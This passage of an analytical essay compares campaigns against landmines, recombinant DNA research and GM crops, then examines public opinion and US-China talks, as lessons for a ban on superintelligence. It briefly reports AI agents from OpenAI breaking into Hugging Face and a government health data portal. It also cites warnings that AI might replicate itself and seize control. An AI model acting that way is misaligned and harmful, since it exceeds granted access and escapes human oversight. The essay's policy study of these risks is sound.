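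The campaign also had to answer generals who called mines essential. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study by a retired British officer that found little evidence that mines had decided battles. Serving and retired officers from several countries endorsed the study.

Countries usually negotiate arms treaties by consensus, so any one of them can block a ban. United Nations talks on conventional weapons ended in May 1996 with new restrictions on mines but no prohibition. That October, Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa of about 50 governments sympathetic to a ban. On the last day, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting every country to come to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

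Austria drafted the landmine treaty, and Norway, Belgium, South Africa and other middle-sized states promoted it. At the final negotiations in Oslo, which campaigners attended, a two-thirds majority could adopt the treaty. The United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for mines packaged with anti-tank weapons. The other countries refused, and the Americans withdrew. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. That month, Tun Channareth, a Cambodian survivor, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf.

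Businesses played a small part. Human Rights Watch, one of the founding organisations, wrote to 47 American companies that had made mines or their components, and 17 of them, including Motorola, promised not to do so again. Most of these companies had little to lose, since mines are cheap and brought in a tiny share of their income.

The treaty bans anyone in a member country from using, making, storing or transferring the mines, but it created no inspection body. Members report on themselves each year, and since 1999 the campaign has published *Landmine Monitor*, whose researchers compare those reports with what they find in each country. This is weak verification by the standards of nuclear treaties, but governments tolerated it because a hidden stock of landmines, unlike a hidden stock of warheads, doesn't threaten another country's survival.

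The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but legal trade in the mines almost stopped, and the number of countries producing them fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. The United States had banned exports in 1992, so the treaty did not cause all of the change. *Landmine Monitor* recorded about 9,000 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The number rose again with the wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine.

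### The European withdrawals

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the landmine treaty. Liang (2025), in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, quotes their statement that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland announced on 1 April that it would also leave. According to MAG, a mine-clearing charity, the five withdrawals took effect or were due to take effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, says this is the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

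Campaigners objected that mines would endanger these countries' own civilians for little military gain. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) calls the risk to civilians unnecessary, and INEW's *Statement on Proposed Mine Ban Treaty Withdrawal from Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns* calls mines a weapon "of limited military utility". According to ReliefWeb, Finland had destroyed a stockpile of one million mines by 2015, and Poland had destroyed more than a million by 2016.

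Stohl opposes the five governments' decision but acknowledges that they wanted every available means of deterring a Russian attack. Their case is stronger than it would have been in 1997, because dense Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Those minefields combined anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, with anti-personnel mines, which it bans, so the battle doesn't show how much the anti-personnel mines added.

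More than 160 countries remain in the treaty, but it lost the members that felt most threatened by a neighbour outside it. A ban on superintelligence that left out China or the United States would face the same strain, probably much sooner, because its members would fear that the outsider might gain a decisive advantage.

### Scientists at Asilomar

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins DNA from different organisms and copies it inside a host, often the bacterium *E. coli*. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*. Colleagues warned him that the bacterium lives in human intestines, and he called off the experiment. In July 1974 he and other leading researchers publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments until someone had assessed the danger.

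Molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss precautions for gene-splicing experiments. The 153 participants were 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010). The biologists agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, from laboratory coats for the safest experiments to airlocks and compulsory showers for the most dangerous. They also agreed to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, and to postpone some experiments.

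The participants discussed how to do the research safely, but not whether to do it or whether armies might misuse it, because the organisers had left those questions out. The organisers invited a member of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, but when he couldn't come they rejected the younger colleague he suggested. *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) notes that scholars have long criticised the meeting as insular self-regulation. The criticism is fair, but the biologists had stopped their own work before any accident, and no major AI company did the same when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023.

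In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines, which were binding only on scientists the NIH employed or funded.

### The Cambridge review board

Harvard University, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was then planning a laboratory for experiments at P3, the second-highest of four containment levels. Some of its biologists objected, and a local newspaper reported the dispute. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called public hearings, where he warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended it by three months.

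Vellucci treated gene splicing as a question of public health. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that this was his lasting contribution, because American cities already had broad powers to stop activities that endangered their residents. Cambridge could therefore close a laboratory, even though cities had no power over national research policy.

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board, and he appointed nine residents. Sullivan's letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), explains how he chose them. He decided against a panel of supporters and opponents because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also decided against a panel of scientists because they were the ones in dispute and few of them had open minds.

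Reports that a local business owner chaired the board are close to the truth. Sullivan originally named the city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, chairman and Daniel Hayes, a "Businessman, former Mayor", vice-chairman. By January 1977, when the board had eight members, Hayes was chairman, according to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*. Sullivan did not specify in his letter what kind of business Hayes was in or whether he owned it, and Hayes's experience as mayor may have mattered more than his business background. Another member, the structural engineer William LeMessurier, was a partner in the firm that bore his name.

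The other members included a nun on the staff of a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, a former city councillor and Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University. Scheffler describes Krimsky as sympathetic to Science for the People, so at least one member already had a view. According to Cambridge Day, no member had experience in biological research.

Sullivan gave the members the NIH guidelines and a large amount of material from both sides. They met twice a week for about four months and ran the inquiry like a jury. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the dispute, says they cross-examined experts for and against the research. The Harvard Crimson had reported a two-month deadline, about half the time the board took.

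The board decided unanimously that the research should continue, with stricter safeguards than the NIH required. On 7 February 1977 the council voted nine to none to adopt the board's recommendations in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance banned the most dangerous experiments and required laboratories to train their staff, use specially weakened bacteria at the P3 level, test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, and watch for bacteria surviving in workers' intestines. A new city committee would review every project, and each university's safety committee had to include an outside member of the community. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

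Vellucci had wanted to ban all the research, but he voted for the ordinance after his amendment failed. TIME's *DOOMSDAY* called the ordinance's standards only slightly stricter than the national ones. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the ordinance prohibited work he wanted to do and that the NIH allowed. Both can be right, because the extra rules added little for most experiments but banned a few.

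George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's report. Meselson thought, however, that the requirement for weakened bacteria would have been enough for the highest containment level. Hayes replied that it added caution at little trouble to the researcher. He said the idea had come from a University of Michigan study, so the board did not have to invent its technical rules.

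This is good evidence that people without specialist training can master a technical dispute if they have months to do it. The board also heard the case for a ban and chose safeguards instead, which supports the earlier warning that a citizens' assembly on AI might reject a pause.

### What the rules did to business

The first biotechnology companies in the area initially wanted to avoid the Cambridge rules. Biogen, founded by scientists including Harvard's Walter Gilbert, considered neighbouring cities in 1980. Scheffler found an internal document in which an executive argued for Cambridge, partly because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while other places remained uncertain. Biogen helped revise the ordinance to cover commercial production and accepted inspections and fees in return for a permit it wouldn't have to renew each year.

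The Genetics Institute, a competitor, tried to set up in Somerville, which had no rules on gene splicing. About 200 residents came to discuss its plans, the city refused a permit, and the company moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had rules on gene splicing. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, and according to the City of Cambridge (2017), their safety committees must still include two community members.

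The rules attracted Biogen, but its scientists also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT. California companies grew quickly while moving away from cities that might regulate them. Still, Boston's experience shows that strict local rules need not drive an industry out, and that a company spending millions on a building may prefer known rules to a public fight.

The feared epidemics never came. Peterson reports that scientific workshops in 1977 and 1978 generally concluded that the worst scenarios would not happen, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines. Nobody knew this in 1976, and finding out was worth a delay of about seven months, although a critic can say that Cambridge held up useful research over a danger that did not exist. Bob Neer, who later worked on the city's rules for companies, remembers that residents took the scientists' voluntary pause as proof of danger. The public may read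 a request for a slowdown from employees of AI companies the same way, whatever the employees intend.

### Modified crops and the supermarkets

Breeders make genetically modified crops by inserting or changing genes in the laboratory, often so the plants survive weedkiller or resist insects. Europeans did not reject these crops at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes, which was cheaper than ordinary purée, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans in three years.

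Opinion changed after the first American soybeans modified by Monsanto arrived that autumn, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary beans. Much processed food contained soya, so shoppers couldn't avoid it. In March, after years of saying beef was safe, the British government had admitted that infected beef had probably given people a fatal brain disease, so few people wanted more official assurances about food.

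Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth focused much of their campaigning on supermarkets. British shoppers had little influence over Monsanto, which sold seed to American farmers, but they could easily switch from one supermarket to another. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, including thousands of products under their own names. Campaigners ranked the chains by their policies and got customers to write to them and question their managers.

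The frozen-food chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own products in 1998. After months of hostile newspaper coverage in early 1999, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Tesco and others did the same, followed by the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé. The sociologist Rachel Schurman, who studied the campaign, attributes much of its success to the structure of the food industry. Retailers could drop modified ingredients cheaply because ordinary ones were available, and weedkiller-resistant soya had no benefit that customers would miss.

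Governments followed with restrictions. The European Union approved no new modified crops from late 1998 until 2004, then required labels on food that contained them. Since 2015 its members have been able to ban cultivation, and most have done so. European farmers grow only one modified variety, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain. The campaign succeeded where shoppers could see the ingredient on a label, but Europe still imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year for animal feed, most of it modified, because meat and milk from those animals need no label.

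### Whether the campaign blocked useful crops

Critics say that campaigners frightened the public with weak evidence and kept a useful technology from people who needed it. In 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats. The story helped start the British panic, but the Royal Society found his experiments too flawed to support the claim. The US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than other crops. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that modified crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%.

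The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues that European attitudes also discouraged African governments from using the technology. Zambia refused modified maize as food aid in 2002, when nearly three million of its people were short of food. Greenpeace opposed golden rice, which researchers designed to prevent blindness caused by vitamin A deficiency, and in 2024 a Philippine court stopped farmers from growing it commercially.

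Campaigners reply that people were entitled to know what they were eating and that companies had denied them the choice. British field trials published in 2003 also gave them some support, finding that the weedkillers used with modified beet and oilseed rape left fewer weeds and seeds for insects and birds, although modified maize was better for wildlife than ordinary maize. Technical problems that opponents did not cause also delayed golden rice for years.

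The reply justifies labels and field trials, but not the claims about health or the opposition to a heavily tested crop meant for malnourished children. A campaign with poor evidence can still succeed because supermarkets lose little by giving in, so success doesn't show that the campaigners were right.

Modified crops also show how a conditional ban could outlast scientific agreement on safety. The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its ban only after there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Scientists came close to a consensus that modified crops are safe to eat, but public support never followed in much of Europe. An AI company could reasonably fear that a ban with both conditions would become permanent, but someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would accept that risk.

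### Comparing the campaigns

The table compares the cases with the two nuclear campaigns described earlier.

| Campaign | Visible harm | Substitutes | Producers | Split among businesses | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, to 1963 | Fallout in milk and teeth | Underground tests | Three states, then four | No real role | Easy in the open air | Partial ban; tests moved underground |
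| Nuclear freeze, 1980s | None yet, but memories of Hiroshima | None | Two superpowers | A few executives in support | Hard inside factories | No freeze, but earlier talks |
| CFCs | Predicted, then the ozone hole | Easy for sprays, later for cooling | A small number of companies | Johnson Wax, later DuPont | Few factories to count | Nearly eliminated worldwide |
| Landmines | Dead and injured civilians | Other defences | More than 50 countries | Some suppliers withdrew | Self-reporting, checked by campaigners | Broad treaty without the great powers; five exits |
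| Gene splicing in Cambridge | None | Weakened bacteria | Two universities at first | Companies later accepted rules | Local inspections | Research continued under rules |
| Modified crops in Europe | None shown for health | Ordinary crops | A few seed companies | Retailers against seed companies | Laboratory tests of food | Hardly any grown; feed still imported |

Visible harm helped campaigns but was not necessary, since European shoppers rejected modified crops without it. The availability of cheap substitutes is a better guide to whether a campaign's targets will give way. Companies gave way quickly on spray propellants and modified soya, which had such substitutes, but governments did not on nuclear weapons, which had none.

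Six cases can't establish such a pattern, particularly because people remember and study campaigns that succeed. Suppose 100 campaigns each have a simple demand, famous supporters and sympathetic victims, and only 5 succeed. Someone who studied only those 5 would find that every success had all three advantages, and would miss the 95 campaigns that had them and failed. Including disappointments such as the Freeze reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because even the Freeze was famous, and historians write far less about petitions that nobody noticed.

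Several veterans of the landmine campaign, including Jody Williams, helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to oppose weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Despite having the same skills, many of the same allies and a Nobel Prize, they did not win a treaty in the campaign's first twelve years. Countries developing such weapons used the consensus rule to slow the talks, and the campaigners had no large population of victims to point to.

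Frontier AI resembles CFCs in that a few large companies produce it and some of them say they would accept common limits. It resembles gene splicing in 1976 in that some of the people doing the work have warned about it and the worst harm is still hypothetical. AI companies are also divided over regulation, as their election spending showed, though no large one has yet given up a profitable line of research the way Johnson Wax gave up CFC propellants.

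The differences are less encouraging. DuPont could give up CFCs and lose only 2% of its revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI. They could still sell today's models and specialised systems under a ban on superintelligence, but governments would have no substitute for the military and economic lead they might expect it to bring. A rival's secret training run would also matter far more than a hidden crate of landmines, so self-reporting and a yearly book by campaigners would not be enough to monitor a ban. Parson found that most substitutes for CFCs came after the limits on them. Companies had put little effort into alternatives while CFCs were still legal, which gives some reason to hope that a ban on superintelligence would lead to more work on specialised AI.

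## From public pressure to international agreement

A treaty on frontier AI would need the consent of at least two governments, and each would need enough support at home to keep its promises. Campaigners can change what their own government is able to accept, but they have much less influence over any other.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other, and each must also satisfy those at home who could block the result, such as legislators, party leaders, generals or large companies. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that could gain enough domestic support in a country. Two leaders can reach a lasting agreement only if their countries' win-sets overlap.

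A leader may sign a treaty in good faith and then fail to get it approved at home, which Putnam called involuntary defection. This happened in 1999, when the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one. In the new Senate, a treaty on AI would therefore need 11 Republican votes, the same number needed to override a veto.

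Suppose countries A and B negotiate over how strictly to limit frontier AI, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban on superintelligence, with inspectors everywhere). B's leaders will accept anything from 4 to 7. They won't admit foreign inspectors in exchange for a weaker deal that leaves A's stronger companies almost unrestricted, and they think a stricter one would slow growth too much. A needs 67 votes to ratify a deal in a senate like the American one.

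| Situation in A | A's win-set | B's win-set | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little public concern: 34 senators reject anything above 3 | 0–3 | 4–7 | None |
| Strong concern: the same 34 now accept up to 6 | 0–6 | 4–7 | 4–6 |
| Strong concern, and another 34 insist on at least 5 | 5–6 | 4–7 | 5–6 |
| Strong concern, and another 34 insist on at least 8 | Empty | 4–7 | None |

In this example, public concern makes an agreement possible by raising the strictest limit that A's senators will accept. A firm demand can then improve the terms, because A's negotiator can truthfully tell B that a treaty at 4 would fail in the senate. But if campaigners persuade 34 senators to reject anything below 8 while 34 others still refuse anything above 6, A can't ratify any treaty.

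Someone who believes that only a ban at 8 or above would prevent extinction may not regret losing a treaty at 5, because it could reassure voters without removing the danger. Whether such a treaty is worth having depends partly on whether governments would tighten it later. They tightened the Montreal Protocol after new evidence on ozone, but the 1963 nuclear test ban remained partial for decades.

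Real negotiators also have to guess at each other's limits. Khrushchev overestimated how few inspections Kennedy could accept, and the mistake cost them months.

### What people say they would accept

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal favoured innovation or safety, relied on government or the companies themselves, and worked nationally or internationally. By varying these features, the researchers could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

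Safety mattered most in people's choices. They chose proposals that favoured safety roughly 56% of the time and proposals that favoured innovation roughly 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap between international and national regulation was only about a quarter as large, with people choosing international proposals roughly 51% or 52% of the time.

Even that slight preference came from only five of the seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that opinion on trade and the environment also tends to follow a country's competitive position. Across all seven countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where one country's mistakes most obviously affect others.

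Respondents did not have to give up anything to choose safety, and none of the proposals concerned superintelligence. Still, on average they rated even the less popular proposals above the midpoint of the scale. An American president who signed an international agreement on AI would therefore probably not face a major public backlash, though few voters seem to be demanding such an agreement.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted by the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. In it, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about possible Chinese leadership at 6 or more. Yet when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, more than half of those who picked one of the listed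 arrangements chose either a multinational partnership or a public-private one.

The researchers conclude that Americans see AI as a contest but still regard cooperative bodies as legitimate. That is fair, but the result supports a treaty with China less than it seems to. A public-private partnership can be entirely American, and a multinational one might include only allies. The most popular answer was "none of the above". The question was also about who should run advanced AI, not who should restrict it.

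The odds that people chose a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher for each extra point of importance they gave to monitoring AI. People who worried more about Chinese dominance were more likely to choose the US government, but this worry had no detectable link to support for a multinational body. Campaigners who convince Americans that AI needs monitoring may therefore make them more open to international oversight, even if they remain suspicious of China. The survey can't show this directly, because it only compared people who already held different views.

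### The danger of restraining only one side

Opponents of a slowdown can object, as critics of disarmament campaigns did, that public pressure acts mainly on democracies. Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out, and the authorities suppress independent protest. A campaign could therefore push the United States towards strict limits without affecting China. If it led to an American law before any treaty existed, American companies would slow down and Chinese ones could catch up. In the payoff table, this is the worst result for the side that slows down.

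Public pressure could even make a treaty less likely. If Chinese negotiators expected Congress to restrain American companies even without a treaty, they would have no reason to offer anything in return.

A prominent supporter of the objection is Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side in talks with China on AI. He said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as claiming that any AI-based attack comes from such models. That can't be right, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, but he could still be right that a one-sided slowdown would weaken America's defences.

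China has its own reason to refuse a mutual slowdown. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A slowdown that kept both countries in their present positions would suit the United States much better than China. The United States might have to offer China something in compensation, such as access to advanced chips, which many in Congress would oppose.

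One reply is to make the restraint conditional. Congress could pass limits that take effect only when the president certifies that China has accepted the same ones. Voters would be pressing for an offer to China, which could get American restraint only by agreeing to the same limits. Forsberg's freeze proposal and the promise that Stop the AI Race wanted from companies were both conditional in this way. But a condition lets either side block the limits by waiting, and development continues in the meantime. Someone who expects any race to end in extinction has little reason to insist on the condition.

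Verification is supposed to deal with cheating. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and enough electricity for a city, so inspectors could count chips, monitor power use and visit data centres. By the earlier calculation, they would need to catch more than half of violations to make cheating not worthwhile. But counting chips doesn't show what they are computing, and better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. A treaty would need inspections inside the buildings or monitoring devices on the chips, and both would worry companies and armies with secrets to protect.

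Current American policy may be making verification harder. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy and was building up its own production. A few foreign suppliers make most advanced chips, and inspectors could use their sales records. The more chips China makes, the smaller the share of its supply those records would cover. Supporters of the controls can answer that having fewer chips slows China's programme, which allows more time whether or not there is ever a treaty.

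The most promising reply is that China's leaders may want limits on AI for their own reasons. Soviet leaders accepted arms treaties even though voters couldn't force them to. If the Chinese government fears losing control of AI, American campaigners only need to help make the US government willing to negotiate and don't need to reach the Chinese public.

### What Chinese opinion shows

Chinese people are unusually positive about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index reproduces, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population.

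This optimism coexists with support for rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, agreement that AI needs regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Chinese respondents also wanted the government, not companies, to be in charge. They leaned towards safety over innovation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because China punishes some kinds of dissent, respondents may also have given answers close to the official position, which supports both AI and state control over it.

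More of the evidence for Chinese concern comes from scientists and officials. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and several Chinese colleagues met Bengio, Russell and other foreign scientists in Beijing. They jointly called for red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. An official Chinese safety framework published that September warned that AI might one day acquire resources, replicate itself and try to take control from humans. Soares and Hinton make a similar argument.

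Xi Jinping has spoken in similar terms. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he told Trump in November that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Because Global Times is a state newspaper, this is good evidence of what the Chinese government wants others to hear, but weaker evidence of what it would concede.

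The word "control" is also ambiguous. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require chatbots to respect "core socialist values", so "control" can refer to what an AI tells Chinese citizens as well as to whether it might escape its developers. The government is also encouraging the use of AI throughout the economy. Xi could sincerely oppose uncontrolled AI while believing that his own officials can control a very powerful one. Only a negotiation over a specific limit would show whether he is concerned enough to restrict Chinese companies.

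### Campaigns for a treaty

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations signed it. They suggested bans on, for example, letting AI systems control nuclear weapons or replicate themselves without human permission, but left the choice to governments. This made the proposal easier to accept than a complete prohibition, because governments could begin with limits they already favoured. A few weeks before the deadline, governments did not appear close to such an agreement.

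American and Chinese leaders had already agreed on one of those suggestions. In November 2024, ten months before the Global Call, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement suggests that governments accept a red line most readily when neither side wants to cross it.

The statement ControlAI asked British legislators to sign called for national regulation. Its Canadian statement goes further, saying Canada "should negotiate an international 'trust but verify' regime" to prohibit superintelligence. Reagan used the phrase "trust but verify" during the INF negotiations. The Canadian signatories include three Liberal and four Conservative members of Parliament, seven senators, and one member who signed on behalf of the pro-independence Bloc Québécois. Two of the Liberals, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, are former cabinet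 ministers.

Support from several political parties would help a treaty survive a change of government. Canada went ahead without the great powers on landmines, but it can't do so on AI because it has none of the leading frontier companies. It could more realistically design inspections, host talks and recruit other governments. The statement doesn't mention what Canada would offer to persuade either great power to join.

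Britain's House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January 2026. García Martínez says peers repeatedly asked ministers about their plans for superintelligence and whether they would consider prohibiting it. Such questions make a government defend its position in public, but ministers can answer them without changing policy.

Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, has a more ambitious goal and a much smaller organisation. His Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants about a dozen people with influence on Trump, including Vice-President JD Vance, Elon Musk and Steve Bannon, to persuade him to take the lead on a treaty with Xi. Guerreschi argues that a treaty signed by 100 countries would not matter without Trump and Xi. In Putnam's framework, the coalition is trying to change what a negotiator wants, which is sensible because a leader can refuse a deal that his country would accept.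 But even if a president wanted a treaty, 67 senators would still have to approve it.

The original Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would give up their bombs only after inspections were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations. They could not agree on who should act first, and a treaty on AI would face the same dispute between the country that is ahead and the country that is behind.

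Guerreschi says that 77% of American voters support a strong international AI treaty, but he doesn't identify the poll. When he wrote, the coalition had received $60,000 and relied on volunteers. There is no public evidence that it has changed the mind of anyone close to Trump. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". MIRI's draft treaty covers inspections in more detail, but it would also need Trump's support.

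### The United Nations and the White House accord

The UN process owes little to the mass protest and summer break-ins of 2026, because the decisions behind it were made a year or more earlier. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise evidence on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to manage AI. Diplomats had planned both since the 2024 Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that grew out of the work of a UN advisory group.

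In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can describe risks but not impose rules, and its mandate excludes military AI. It could still narrow the scientific dispute, as the 1986 ozone assessment did for CFCs. The Global Dialogue's first meeting was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. It gives smaller countries a place to speak, but the two countries that matter most have been bargaining elsewhere.

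The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is only a domestic promise. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump signed it with the heads of leading technology companies. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and does nothing to slow development, so it would not reassure a Chinese government that worried about American systems.

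Company appeals and the summer's incidents explain the accord better than protest does. The accord followed a month in which AI executives had publicly called for a slowdown, and the signatories were those executives' companies. Public concern may have given Trump a reason to be seen acting a few weeks before the midterms. He chose the mildest option available, as one would expect when so few people vote on the issue.

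### Talks between the United States and China

The US-China talks began as part of trade negotiations. In late September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had held their first dialogue on AI under that arrangement. Officials from the two countries had met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second meeting followed.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington and made the new talks more formal. They agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general,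 so the name doesn't mean that the two sides are negotiating over superintelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry also gave November as the date of the next round.

The leaders discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks they had promised. Bessent said beforehand that the talks would advance in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a speech in which he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a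 promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Bessent first said it covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered "major" operations. The narrower version would let an autonomous drone choose its own targets as long as a person had launched the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is broader than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons but much less definite.

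None of this limits frontier AI. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd reports that Trump also said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. On the example's scale, the two governments may have found an overlap at about 1.

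The timing and content of the talks suggest that incidents did more than public pressure to produce them. Before the September summit, Bessent said that the planned discussions in Shenzhen would cover out-of-control AI agents and an emergency hotline, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (星島日報, 2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. Even without public protests, either government would want a warning if something similar happened in its own country.

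The midterms can't explain the dialogue, because the two leaders agreed to it five weeks before the vote. They might explain why Trump sounded friendlier to regulation afterwards, though Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the results had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. American domestic politics did visibly affect the Shenzhen meeting, but on farming. Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites a consultant who said a farm deal could help him in agricultural states after his party's losses. Farmers have a clear demand and will vote on it, an incentive that AI campaigners have not yet given a president.

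Warnings from inside the industry also reach legislators more visibly than protests do. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the risk of losing control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, reposted it and called for a pause and a ban that "can't wait until 2027". Although she was responding to Wang's essay, public concern may have made it easier for her to take that position.

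Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The incident channel still needs much practical work, whatever they announce there. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to share, and probably assign technical staff. Campaigners may have more influence over the reporting requirement than over what the presidents say in Miami, because Congress could pass a reporting law without waiting for China or slowing American companies down.
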